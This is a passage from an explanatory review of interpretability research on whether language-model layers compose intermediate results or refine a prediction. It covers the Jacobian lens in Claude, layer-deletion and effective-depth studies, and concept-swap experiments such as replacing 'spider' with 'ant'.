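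In the tea-and-coffee model after layer 1, the J-lens vector for "coffee" is (0, 1, 1), because layer 2 will add the third number to the second number. The state is (2, 1, 3), so the J-lens gives "coffee" a score of 4. The logit lens leaves out the third number, so it gives "coffee" a score of 1.

The J-lens and the tuned lens agree exactly on this toy example because its layers are linear. They differ when later layers respond non-linearly. Suppose one number in the residual stream is 1 when the text is about a spider and 0 otherwise, and a later layer adds a point to the score of "eight" if that number is above 0.5. In the training texts, a 1 always goes with the extra point, so the tuned lens learns to list "eight" as soon as the number is 1. But a tiny change, from 1 to 1.01 or from 0 to 0.01, doesn't affect whether the later layer adds the point, so the J-lens shows no connection with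 "eight". If the same number also continues through the stream and slightly raises the score of "spider", the J-lens lists "spider".

Real layers are smoother than this switch, so the difference between the J-lens and the tuned lens is one of degree. Where the later layers are almost linear, the J-lens could also show the final answer early. When applied to the toy model's embedding, it gives "coffee" 88%, the same as the tuned lens.

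### The J-space

A vocabulary usually has many more tokens, and therefore many more J-lens vectors, than the residual stream has dimensions, so one can write any activation as a sum of these vectors in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points that one can reach by adding up only a small number k of J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative coefficients. An activation's J-space component is the nearest such point, and the remainder is the rest of the activation. In practice, they find the component with an algorithm that adds one vector at a time.

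Geometrically, the J-space is a large collection of cones, one for each possible choice of k J-lens vectors. It isn't a region set aside for certain contents, despite its name. Gurnee and colleagues set k to 25 because, in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a median of around 25 J-lens vectors improved the reconstruction of an activation more than random directions did.

The J-space component accounted for at most 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions would explain. When the team split the model's representations of single concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, the inside part held only 6 to 7% of the variance. Yet it had most of the influence on what the model reported. The team asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category and name it, and swapped the item it had chosen for another. A swap inside the J-space brought the new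 item into the model's five likeliest outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large swap outside it.

The J-space accounts for only a small share of the variance, but that alone is weak evidence of how much of the model's processing someone reading it would miss. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that the J-lens's averaging favours directions whose effects later in the model are large and similar from one context to the next. The activations may move very little or a great deal along such a direction, so it can explain anywhere from almost none to almost all of the variance.

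### One forward pass through three lenses

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on prompts whose necessary intermediate steps they knew. One was an indirect question about the colour of Mars. The J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively higher layers of Sonnet 4.5. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in the lower 58% of the network. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way up, and "Mars" appeared further down its list in some layers.

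Someone using only the tuned lens would conclude that the model had guessed "red" early and become surer of it, while someone using the J-lens would see one idea lead to another. The tuned lens is the best of the three at predicting the model's output, which it was designed to do, and the J-lens is the worst in most layers. So how well a lens predicts the answer is a poor guide to whether it picks up the steps towards it.

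The team ran a broader test on six kinds of prompt, each with a known intermediate word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. The J-lens ranked these words higher than the other lenses did in all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two kinds, including questions that chain two facts, and large for the other four. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing when the next token was a full stop or a line break, because it mostly listed that token. Removing the direction that the J-lens assigned to an intermediate word changed the answers to the chained questions about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions. This is better evidence than the lists because it doesn't depend on a person recognizing a word.

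The tuned lens had another weakness in the lower third of Sonnet 4.5, where its matrix was practically the identity and its advantage over the logit lens came entirely from the constant vector, which is the same for every input. Some of the early improvement that looks like a developing prediction may therefore come from a fixed correction for average word frequencies. Belrose and colleagues' models may differ, and Anthropic's team had an interest in showing that its own lens was better.

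The article *J-Space* (2026) has a smaller example that is easy to repeat on an open model. The model is Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, and the prompt is "the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens shows words like "been" and "not" in the middle layers, "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The J-lens shows "spiders" by layer 21 and ranks it at the top from layer 22 to 24, followed by "legs" and "claws" in later layers. The article points out that a list containing "spider" looks convincing partly because we already know the answer.

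### Replications on open models

One attempt to reproduce the J-lens's advantage on GPT-2 failed. It compared the lenses by how highly they ranked the model's own next token. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, and fitting it on five times as much text made no real difference. Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worse at this task in Claude, so this result alone doesn't contradict theirs. But the J-lens also did worse when the target was one of the next few tokens after that, where its averaging over later positions should help, and in GPT-2 medium the gap widened for tokens further ahead.

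GPT-2 may be an unusually hard case for the J-lens, because the logit lens works so well on it and both versions are tiny by current standards. A separate analysis of GPT-2 medium found that a few strong directions, mostly tied to grammar and punctuation, dominated the averaged matrix J. Adding a multiple of the identity, to give J + λI, improved the predictions at every layer. Some of this improvement was inevitable, because the J-lens approaches the logit lens as λ grows. But at layer 12 the mixture did slightly better than the logit lens alone, so the Jacobian also contributed.

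Results on larger open models are more favourable. *JLence*, an independent reproduction published as code, covers four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. One prompt asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B, the J-lens ranks "Paris" first by layer 25, with "France" close behind, while the logit lens doesn't show "Paris" until layer 31. The prompt is a fair test of whether the J-lens can read a layer that the logit lens can't, but it is a weak test of reasoning, because the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and a model could get the answer by association.

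Model size seems to affect which lens better predicts the model's top token from the middle layers. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the logit lens equals or beats the J-lens. In the 7-billion version, the J-lens is right 11% of the time at layer 19, compared with 3% for the logit lens. If this trend is general, the failure on GPT-2 and the success on Claude are compatible, but nobody has yet tested enough sizes of one model family to establish that.

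*JLence* lists five of six findings as reproduced, but this count is generous because it includes the code passing its own correctness checks and a set of answers to questions like "Who are you?" that the project itself calls anecdotal. The finding that failed to reproduce was among the most important. Gurnee and colleagues had found that removing J-space directions damaged multi-step reasoning while leaving routine tasks mostly intact. In Gemma 2 9B, removing 40 such directions reduced performance on multi-step questions by 36%, but removing 40 random directions reduced it by 32% and harmed routine tasks more than removing the J-space directions did. The project used a cruder method than Anthropic's to choose the directions, so the failure could be due to the method, the size of the models or a flaw in the original claim.

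Researchers who received Anthropic's paper before publication also reproduced several of its results on Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens fitted on only 25 texts. This is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that 10 texts are enough for the J-lens to beat the other two. The lens is therefore easy to check on any model with published weights, but outsiders still have to rely on Anthropic's measurements for Claude, whose weights are secret.

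### What the Jacobian lens can miss

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can fully identify only concepts that a single token can express. "Blackmail" takes more than one token in Claude's vocabulary and shows up as "black", which a reader could easily overlook. "Photosynthesis" shows up as "phot". What the lens can find therefore depends partly on how the model's vocabulary splits text into tokens. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that each stand for a whole phrase, and researchers who tested Qwen 3.6 27B found tokens meaning "what does this mean?" in the J-lens after ambiguous sentences. An English-centred vocabulary might have no single token for that question.

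Gurnee and colleagues offer two partial remedies. Their template lens covers about 12,700 common words of any length. For each word, they had Claude write passages that stop just before it, averaged the model's activations at the stopping point, and found the direction that best distinguishes them from activations before other words. This lens finds four-token words about as well as one-token words, but it sometimes jumps to the answer as the tuned lens does, presumably because it too learns from what usually comes next. Their oracle lens uses two more trained models to describe an activation in short phrases, which takes much more compute.

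A list of words also has no grammar. If the J-lens showed "gardener", "cook" and "poison", a reader could guess that the model was representing a murder, but couldn't tell who killed whom. Gurnee and colleagues think it plausible that the model binds its concepts together in a way the lens doesn't capture. They also can't make sense of the top words at some positions, and they haven't measured how often this happens.

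Averaging can also hide effects that vary by context. If a direction makes "yes" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely in the other half, its average effect is zero and the J-lens misses it, however strongly the model relies on it. The lens works best for concepts that have the same effect in almost every context. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) raises a related concern about averaging across positions, because the strong effects are concentrated in a small fraction of position pairs, many of them a position's effect on itself. The paper treats the rest as noise and proposes building the lens only from the strongest pairs. That would give a cleaner average, but might also remove rare long-range effects that would be useful for detecting plans.

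The J-lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model. Perhaps these layers contain nothing that could be put into words, because they are still assembling tokens into words and phrases. Or they may contain such content, but the lens misses it because one average matrix is too crude an approximation of the many layers that follow. Statistics computed with the lens can't show which explanation is right, since a failing lens would distort them too. Gurnee and colleagues made one measurement without the lens, by feeding Sonnet 4.5 blends of two country names. In the early layers the activations varied smoothly with the blend, and from about 38% of the way up they switched sharply to one country or the other. This shows that something in the model changes near the depth where the J-lens becomes readable, but earlier layers could still contain readable content.

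## Removing, reordering and repeating layers

Researchers can study layers without a lens by deleting one, swapping it with its neighbour or running it twice, and measuring how much worse the model performs. Of the two machines that computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the refining machine still came close to 49 with a layer missing, while the composing machine ended at 7 without its first layer. Removing a layer from a language model also usually changes its output only slightly. Many researchers take this as evidence for refinement, though there can be other reasons why a model still works without a layer.

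### Deleting and swapping layers

In 2016 Veit and colleagues proposed an explanation for why residual image networks still work after a layer is deleted. At each layer, a signal can pass through the computation or skip it, so a network with L layers contains 2^L paths from input to output, most of which pass through far fewer than L layers. Deleting one layer removes only the half of the paths that run through it. On this view, a deep residual network is more like a large collection of shallow networks than one long chain.

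Some language models also keep working when layers are removed. Gromov and colleagues (2024) removed up to half the layers of some models with little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Balef and colleagues report that Qi Sun and colleagues could remove some middle layers without catastrophic failure.

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) reports the effects of deleting single layers and swapping neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, tested on a million tokens of text. The altered models mostly kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and so was swapping the last two layers in the Pythia models.

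The first layer may be a special case. Pythia runs attention and the feed-forward network in parallel within each layer, so the first feed-forward network depends only on the current token and in effect extends the embedding. Without it, all the higher layers receive input unlike any they received in training.

In the middle of the models, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. This suggests that a layer can still do useful work one place out of order, and that neighbouring layers share a format to some extent. Layers that can be swapped may still depend on each other, as the example of the three doubling layers showed. GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia, perhaps because OpenAI trained it with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy.

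The damage looks larger when measured by perplexity than by the share of correct top guesses. Kim and Lim removed runs of neighbouring layers from models with published weights. Removing two middle layers from the 24-layer Pythia-410M raised perplexity from 34.7 to 68.2, even though those layers had scored as safe to remove on a measure of redundancy. This means the model typically gave the correct token about half the probability it had before.

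In some models, the location of the missing layers also matters a great deal. In the 32-layer Pythia-6.9B, removing layers 26 to 29 doubled perplexity from 19.3 to 38.8, but removing layers 3 to 6 raised it to 8,146. In Amber-7B, which also has 32 layers, the location made little difference. Perplexity rose from 11.0 to 40.7 without layers 3 to 6 and to 44.9 without layers 27 to 30. Late layers are therefore not always more dispensable than early ones.

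### Self-repair

Deleting a layer can make its contribution look smaller than it is, because later layers may make up for the loss. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair. In the refining machine, the first layer adds 24.5 of the final 45.94. Without it, each later layer adds twice as much as usual, starting with the second, which adds 24.5 instead of 12.25, and the machine ends at 42.875. Deleting the first layer therefore lowers the result by only 3.06, an eighth of what that layer adds.

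Balef and colleagues list self-repair among the evidence for refinement, since it can arise when several layers do overlapping work, but a network that composes can also repair itself. Suppose the first layer writes 21, the sum of 4 + 17, and a later layer computes that sum only if the place for it is empty. Deleting the first layer would then do no harm, even though every later step normally uses the 21 it wrote. Replacing the 21 with a wrong number would reveal this dependence, because the place would be filled and the later layer would not recompute the sum. Swapping an encoded value is therefore often a better test of composition than removing a layer.

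### Running layers more than once

Qi Sun and colleagues found that repeating a single layer degraded language models severely, more than skipping middle layers did. This suggests that neighbouring layers are not interchangeable, because if they were, repeating one should do little harm.

Lys and colleagues repeated blocks of layers in Gemma 2 2B and tested it on WinoGrande, in which the model works out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The normal model scored 68.75%. Plain repetition always lowered accuracy, and for some blocks it fell almost to chance. When they averaged the repeated states with the ordinary one, repeating layers 10 to 13 worked best and raised the score to 69.53%. They chose that block by its results on WinoGrande, so other benchmarks are a fairer test.

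The changes elsewhere were small. Simple averaging raised or matched the normal score in 11 of 12 tests of two Gemma models, but lowered it in three of five tests of Llama 3 8B. Across all the models, benchmarks and averaging methods, only a rise from 25.0% to 26.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, exceeded the reported margin of error. Random noise of the same size usually had no effect or slightly lowered the score. So a small change in the direction of a second pass may help Gemma a little, but these models were not trained to reuse their layers. Training can change the result, as in Balef and colleagues' tabular model, where one repeated layer performed about as well as six separate ones.

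### The second half of Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues make the most detailed case that part of a language model refines its output. They mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ran most of their measurements on ten problems from GSM8K.

They first measured the length of each layer's update relative to the length of the residual stream. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network, fell sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. Some decline is expected because each sublayer rescales its input to a standard length, so its output doesn't grow with the stream. If every layer added a vector of length 1 at right angles to the ones before, the stream would have length √n after n layers. The fifth layer's update would then be 50% as long as the stream it was added to, and the 65th layer's only 12.5%. But this effect is gradual and can't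 by itself explain the sharp drop. The drop came at about the depth where, as described earlier, the updates switched from pointing mostly against the stream to pointing along it.

Next they skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the update of each later layer changed. If u is a later layer's normal update and u′ its update after the skip, the measure is

|u − u′| / |u|.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later layers' updates considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. These changes are the largest over all positions and prompts, because the model might need some late layers only occasionally. Yet layers in the second half mattered about as much as the others for the model's output.

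A second version of the experiment skipped a layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the effects after that position. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect on these later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. The logit lens's predictions also began to converge on the model's output about halfway through the model.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half of the layers gathers information and may build on its own results, while the second half adjusts the probabilities for the current token. They argue mostly by elimination. The late layers affect the output, but other layers hardly use their results, either for the current token or for later ones. The remaining possibility is that the late layers change the prediction directly.

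This is refinement only in a loose sense. A layer that corrects an estimate has to respond to the current estimate. In the refining machine, skipping the first layer doubles the next layer's update, which gives the highest value on Csordás and colleagues' scale of 0 to 1. Llama's late layers responded weakly to each other, so their updates look more like independent adjustments to the result. Lad and colleagues call their third stage "prediction ensembling" for a similar reason.

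Two of the findings are also less independent than they seem. If a late layer's update is short compared with the stream, skipping it barely changes the input to the layers above, so their updates should stay much the same. The weak influence of late layers on future tokens is also partly structural. A result that layer 70 writes at one position is available at later positions only to the ten layers above it, so there is little benefit in learning to write reusable results there.

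Csordás and colleagues also asked whether deeper models do anything new with their extra layers. They trained linear maps from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B (28 layers) to each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B (48 layers). If the larger model performed new kinds of computation, some of its layers should have been hard to predict from the smaller one. Instead, layers at the same relative depth matched best. They infer that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers.

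The comparison covers only one pair of models from one family. It also measures error over the whole activation, so it could miss small but important contents, like the J-space in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The smaller model could lack an intermediate result of that size without much effect on the match.

Most other models in the study followed roughly the same pattern as Llama 3.1 70B, but Qwen 3 32B was a clear exception. Its early layers seemed to work independently of what earlier positions had computed, until a single layer at about layer 40 collected results from many of the layers below. Its late layers still had little effect on future tokens. Ten problems are enough to find a large average effect, but too few to rule out that some inputs make one late layer depend on another. Still, among 132 models, the deeper ones performed better even after the researchers controlled for width.

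### Effective depth in later studies

In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) repeated many of these measurements on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They confirmed the main pattern and found that models of different sizes switched from building features to refining them at roughly the same fraction of their depth. Versions trained to write long chains of thought didn't switch later, so their better reasoning seems to come from writing more rather than from using more layers per token. Like Csordás and colleagues, they found no sign that the models used more depth on harder problems.

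However, the location of the switch depended heavily on how they defined it. One definition was the layer where updates start to point along the stream, which was layer 43 of 64 in Qwen 2.5 32B on one benchmark. Two others used the logit lens. One was the layer where the difference from the final prediction halves (layer 60), and the other was the layer where the top five tokens begin to overlap with the final five (layer 61). By the first definition, about a third of the network refines, but by the other two only the last few layers do.

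The logit lens is unreliable here because it can't decode a prediction that is still in another format. Lombardo and colleagues found that in the middle layers of Qwen 2.5 models, a trained lens could identify the final token at a good share of positions, while the logit lens almost always failed. A late jump in the logit lens may therefore mark where the model converts its prediction into the output format. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their logit-lens measures are somewhat unstable. For one small model, the switch came at layer 1 on GSM8K and at layer 20 or later on the other two benchmarks.

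Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, place refinement much earlier. They found that the top predictions in early layers were mostly very common words, which later layers replaced with words that suit the context. They describe this as guessing and then refining. But a readout is also likely to produce common words when it has no specific information to decode, so the early "guess" may come from the readout and not the model.

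Recent work suggests that late layers are weak because of training. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) describes the "curse of depth", in which the deep layers of models that rescale the input to each sublayer pass the stream through almost unchanged. *CascadeFormer* (2026) instead attributes the redundancy to how training distributes its error signal among the layers, with evidence from models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. If either account is right, weak late layers are a side effect of current designs, and models with other designs may use their late layers more.

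*DepthBench* (2026) compared architectures with different residual connections and found that the first few layers were important in almost all of them. Their importance could hide differences among the later layers in an overall average, so the study measured only the last three quarters of each network.

*Write Back the Δ* (2026) points out that a short update can still be important. The output of late layers can be partly redundant even when the computation behind it is informative. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) contrasts the findings of Csordás and colleagues with theoretical work in which depth limits the algorithms transformers can implement and the reasoning problems they can solve. The two are compatible, because the theory describes what extra layers make possible and the experiments measure how trained models use them.

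### Where the stages begin and end

Lad and colleagues base their four stages on other evidence besides layer deletion. In the early layers, attention goes disproportionately to the previous five tokens, which fits the idea that these layers join pieces of words and names. The logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction until about halfway through the model. From there on, a growing number of neurons raise the scores of particular words. These "prediction neurons" are most common about 85% of the way through, and in the last layers they are outnumbered by neurons that lower scores.

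To test whether such neurons act together, Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes that used several neurons were more accurate than probes that used one, and sometimes more accurate than the model itself. This is weak evidence for voting, because several informative signals almost always predict better than one, however the model combines them. The researchers also caution that their stages overlap and describe averages over many tokens, and that particular kinds of token may follow a different pattern.

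In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues use the Jacobian lens to find three bands of layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them by percentage of depth, from 0 to 100. Several statistics change at about 38. Below that, the lens's word lists look close to random and change from one token to the next. Above it, a few words stand out, and the same word tends to stay at the top over nearby positions. At about 92, the lists turn into predictions of the next token. The directions that the lens assigns to words also fall into three blocks, with similar arrangements within each block.

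The borders are probably less sharp than they appear. Gurnee and colleagues note that sampling only some of the layers exaggerates the sharpness, and that the change is more gradual in some models.

Their experiment with blended country names doesn't depend on the lens. They replaced the embedding of a country in an ordinary sentence, such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", with a mixture of two countries A and B:

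e(α) = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A.

They increased α from 0 to 1 for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences, and recorded the residual vector h(α) at that position in each sampled layer. They then measured how far h(α) had moved along the straight line from the vector for pure B to the vector for pure A. This share is 0 when α is 0, and 1 when α is 1. In symbols, with d = h(1) − h(0), it is

share(α) = (h(α) − h(0)) · d / |d|².

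This measure varied smoothly in the early layers, where a 60:40 mixture of embeddings gave roughly a 60:40 mixture of activations, but switched sharply between 0 and 1 from about layer 38. Even for the most ambiguous mixtures, the middle and late layers tended to settle on one country, though not the same one in every sentence.

A sharp commitment doesn't prove that a new kind of computation has started. Suppose every layer replaced the share x with 3x² − 2x³, which pushes values away from one half. A share of 0.60 would become 0.65, 0.72, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97 over five layers. The timing counts against such steady sharpening, because the share followed the mixture through the early layers and the switch then stayed about equally sharp from layer 38 upwards. But five layers of sharpening might fit between a few of the sampled layers. The experiment is good evidence that something changes near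 that depth, but weaker evidence that the layers on either side do different kinds of work.

Lombardo and colleagues found three phases in eight Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They trained a lens for each layer, identified the directions in the residual stream that the lens corrected most strongly, and compared these directions between neighbouring layers. On average, the similarity rose over the first 20% of the network, stayed nearly level for the next 59% and fell over the last 21%. The researchers suggest that the first phase collects candidates for the next token, the second raises one candidate above the others, and the third converts that candidate to the output format. The layers' updates to the residual stream also became up to ten times as long in the third phase.

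The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for these interpretations is correlational. Their method looks for one border in each half of the network, so it always returns two. The share of positions where the trained lens ranked the final token first rose continuously through all three phases. The phases might therefore be sections of one gradual process.

The different methods put the borders in quite different places:

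| What the researchers measured | Models | Where the change comes, as a share of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Logit-lens progress and types of neuron | GPT-2, Pythia, Phi | About 50%, then 85–90% |
| Direction of updates and effects of skipping | Llama 3.1 70B | About 50% |
| Direction of updates | Qwen 2.5 | Mostly 56–75% |
| Agreement of the logit lens with the output | Qwen 2.5 | Mostly 75–97% |
| Directions that a trained lens corrects most | Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 | About 20%, then 79% |
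| Jacobian-lens statistics | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 38%, then 92% |

Some of the variation must come from the models, but the two methods that the same researchers applied to Qwen 2.5 also disagree. The studies broadly agree that the lowest layers handle local context and the top layers prepare the output. They agree much less about the middle layers, where a monitor would look for reasoning that the model doesn't write out.

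They also disagree about what happens when a model gets deeper. Lombardo and colleagues estimated that 89% of the layers added in larger Qwen 2.5 models went to the middle phase, or about 18 of the 20 layers that separate the 1.5B model from the 14B model. The last phase didn't grow at all. If the larger model were a stretched version of the smaller one, every phase should have grown in proportion. The linear maps could still show a roughly diagonal pattern even if the phases grew unevenly. Neither result establishes that the extra middle layers do anything new, since they could all be helping to choose among the same candidates.

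### Redundancy and rare inputs

A model could still work after a layer is removed because several layers do the same job, even if none of them improves an earlier estimate. Liu and colleagues tested this by examining how the loss falls as models get deeper. If n layers make independent estimates with errors of similar size, the error of their average shrinks as 1/√n. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss that depends on depth should fall as 1/n. If the layers instead follow a smooth path in small steps, this part should fall faster, as 1/n³ once training is complete.

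Liu and colleagues fitted about 200 data points from DeepMind's Chinchilla models, which range widely in size. The loss fell as n to the power of −1.2 ± 0.3. This fits averaging much better than smooth refinement, but it isn't conclusive, because their small test networks also gave exponents near −1 when they followed a smooth path but hadn't finished training.

A model can have redundant layers and still work in stages. Liu and colleagues gave Pythia-12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". They corrupted the embeddings of "The Space Needle" so that the model failed, then restored one residual vector at a time from a normal run. Restoring a vector in either of two groups of layers could bring the answer back. The earlier group seemed to combine the words of the name and retrieve stored facts about the building, and the later one seemed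 to extract the city. Within each group, the effect varied irregularly from layer to layer, which suggests that the layers shared the work. A model like this could lose one layer from either group and still answer correctly, but it couldn't lose a whole group, so deleting single layers would not reveal that it combines two stages.

Average damage also hides failures on rare inputs. If 5% of tokens needed every layer, a model with a layer missing could still predict the other 95% correctly. That would match Lad and colleagues' best results, even if the model failed on the tokens where it had to work something out.

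Mathematics may be such a case. Csordás and colleagues note that in earlier studies of skipping and reordering layers, performance always fell more on mathematical tasks than on others. This fits the idea that arithmetic depends on chains of intermediate results. But a simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is the length of the answers. A model usually answers a GSM8K problem by writing out many tokens of working, and a mistake in any one of them can spoil the result, whereas a multiple-choice question needs only one choice. If a damaged model got each token right 95% of the time, it would complete 20 tokens without a mistake only 36% of the time. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to remove layers and test the model on mathematical questions with one-token answers and no written working.

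Gurnee and colleagues made a similar comparison by removing parts of the activations instead of whole layers. In Sonnet 4.5, they deleted the ten most active J-lens directions at each position across a band of layers. The model's top prediction stayed the same at most positions in ordinary text, so an average over such text would have made these directions look almost dispensable. But on questions that required the model to combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step, the most extensive version of the deletion brought accuracy close to zero. GSM8K accuracy also fell much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer directly. One would expect the opposite if the deletion mainly harmed long answers. The selective damage did not appear in *JLence*'s cruder test on Gemma 2 9B, however, so for now the evidence for it comes mainly from Anthropic's own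 measurements.

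## Intermediate results and plans inside one forward pass

If a model fails after researchers delete part of an activation, the model needed that part, but the researchers still don't know what for. Replacing an intermediate result can show what the model used it for, as when overwriting 21 with 30 made the composing machine answer 67. Anthropic's researchers have run a version of this replacement test on Claude.

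### Replacing a spider with an ant

One of their prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Neither the prompt nor the answer, 8, contains the word "spider". A model could first work out that the animal is a spider and then retrieve its number of legs. It could also produce the same output by going straight from "legs" and "webs" to 8, because those words often occur together in its training data.

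In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues found "spider" among the Jacobian lens's top words in the middle layers. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" at every position and let the forward pass continue, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

The swap uses the directions that the lens assigns to the two words. Call them v_s for "spider" and v_t for "ant". Any activation h is a sum of some amount of each, plus a remainder at right angles to both:

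h = c_s v_s + c_t v_t + r.

The swap exchanges the two amounts and leaves the remainder alone:

h′ = c_t v_s + c_s v_t + r.

Suppose the "spider" vector v_s is (1, 0, 0), the "ant" vector v_t is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation is (5.6, 0.8, 4). The activation is then 5 v_s + 1 v_t plus a remainder of (0, 0, 4). Swapping the coefficients gives 1 v_s + 5 v_t plus the same remainder, or (4, 4, 4). The swap therefore preserves anything the remainder encodes about webs, legs or grammar.

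The answer 6 is much better evidence than an arbitrary wrong answer, such as "four" or "many", which general damage to the activation could have produced. Since 6 is correct for ants, later layers must have used the encoded animal, at least in part, to get the number.

In another example, a prompt asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The model answered with the Chinese word for "big", but the lens also listed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Replacing these with "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". The English words therefore influenced the answer, and they were not just early predictions of the output token, which was in Chinese.

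Another prompt contained a history of choices between A and B, ending in A, and a statement that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad. The model had to answer with one letter. The lens listed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one, and swapping these contents inside the model reversed its choice in both versions. An intermediate result can therefore be a decision, which is closer to what a monitor would look for than the name of an animal.

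### How often the swap works

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the experiment on 50 two-hop prompts, which require two facts in sequence. They picked each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate. A trial counted as a success only if the answer matching the replacement became the model's top output. The swap succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

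These rates don't estimate how often Claude reasons in two steps. The researchers chose questions with an obvious intermediate, which raises the rates. But a swap can fail even when Claude reasons in two steps, because the swap is too weak, Claude doesn't have the second fact about the replacement, or the true intermediate is also encoded somewhere the swap doesn't change.

The swap could also succeed without any intermediate step. The "spider" direction might overlap with the direction for "8", since the two ideas go together, and the "ant" direction might overlap with the one for "6". Swapping the animals would then push the output directly from 8 towards 6, even if the model never used the animal to find the number.

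The researchers tested this by swapping either the intermediates (spider and ant) or the answers (8 and 6) at different depths. If the animal swap worked only through a hidden component of "6", it should take effect in the same layers as the answer swap. It took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. One would expect this order if the model calculated the number from the animal, since swapping the animal can only work before the calculation and swapping the number can only work after it.

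The sampled layers are about four percentage points apart, so the gap covers roughly four of them. The gap is a median over the successful trials in Sonnet 4.5, so it may have been much smaller for some questions. Still, it is the best evidence in the study that the two steps happen in sequence, because it rules out an explanation that would otherwise account for most of the swap results.

A second doubt is that a swap might force the new concept on the model in a way that doesn't resemble its normal processing, because the lens picks out directions that make the model more likely to say a word. To check, the team built a vector for each intermediate without using the lens. They averaged the model's activations over several prompts that implied the same intermediate through different clues, then subtracted the average for all intermediates. They split each vector into a part inside the J-space,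 which held roughly 10 to 15% of its variance, and a part outside it.

| What the researchers swapped | Prompts or trials | Answer changed to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions for the intermediate, Haiku 4.5 | 50 | 54% |
| The same, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | 50 each | 70% |
| Lens directions, in a second set of questions | 90 | 60% |
| Averaged activations, part inside the J-space | 90 | 61% |
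| Averaged activations, part outside the J-space | 90 | 28% |
| Part outside, with the J-space contents held fixed | 90 | 6% |

The small part inside the J-space changed the answer as often as the lens directions did. The larger part outside it changed the answer less than half as often. It did so mostly by altering the J-space contents in later layers, since holding those contents at their normal values nearly eliminated its effect.

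An intermediate result is more useful to a model if many later operations can take it as input. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the same swap of encoded concepts, such as France for China, would change the model's answers to questions about a country's capital, language and continent. Across sixteen question types covering countries, months, animals and number words, the model gave the answer that matched the swapped-in concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was applied at double strength. The prompts name the original concept, so they test whether later layers use an encoded concept, but not whether the model worked it out.

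Swaps worked most reliably for countries and least reliably for number words. They tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens before the swap. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or it encodes them in directions that don't match the lens's directions for number words. Either way, the swap is a poor tool for studying arithmetic.

### Arithmetic in order

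The evidence for arithmetic comes from reading the layers and from a different kind of intervention. Gurnee and colleagues had Opus 4.5 calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the same sum that the refining and composing machines computed, without writing any working, and it answered 49. They tracked how highly the Jacobian lens ranked the intermediate results, 21 and 42, and the answer, 49, at the last position before the answer.

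The numbers 21, 42 and 49 did not appear in roughly the first third of the network. They then rose through the rankings together until about 71% of the way through the network, where 21 reached the top. The number 42 reached the top about 8% of the network's depth later, and 49 did so only in the final layers.

This is the order in which the composing machine produces the numbers. If the model were only refining a guess at 49, it would be hard to explain why 21 was at the top of its list along the way. The order also suggests that the model added the numbers inside the brackets first, because multiplying out the brackets and adding 8, 34 and 7 would not have involved 21.

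A ranking could still list numbers that the model doesn't use. The researchers therefore used activation patching, copying activations from one run of the model into another and checking how the output changed. Patching affected the calculation at the same depths as in the lens's rankings. The order is therefore more than a pattern in the readout, although the result covers only one form of sum in one model.

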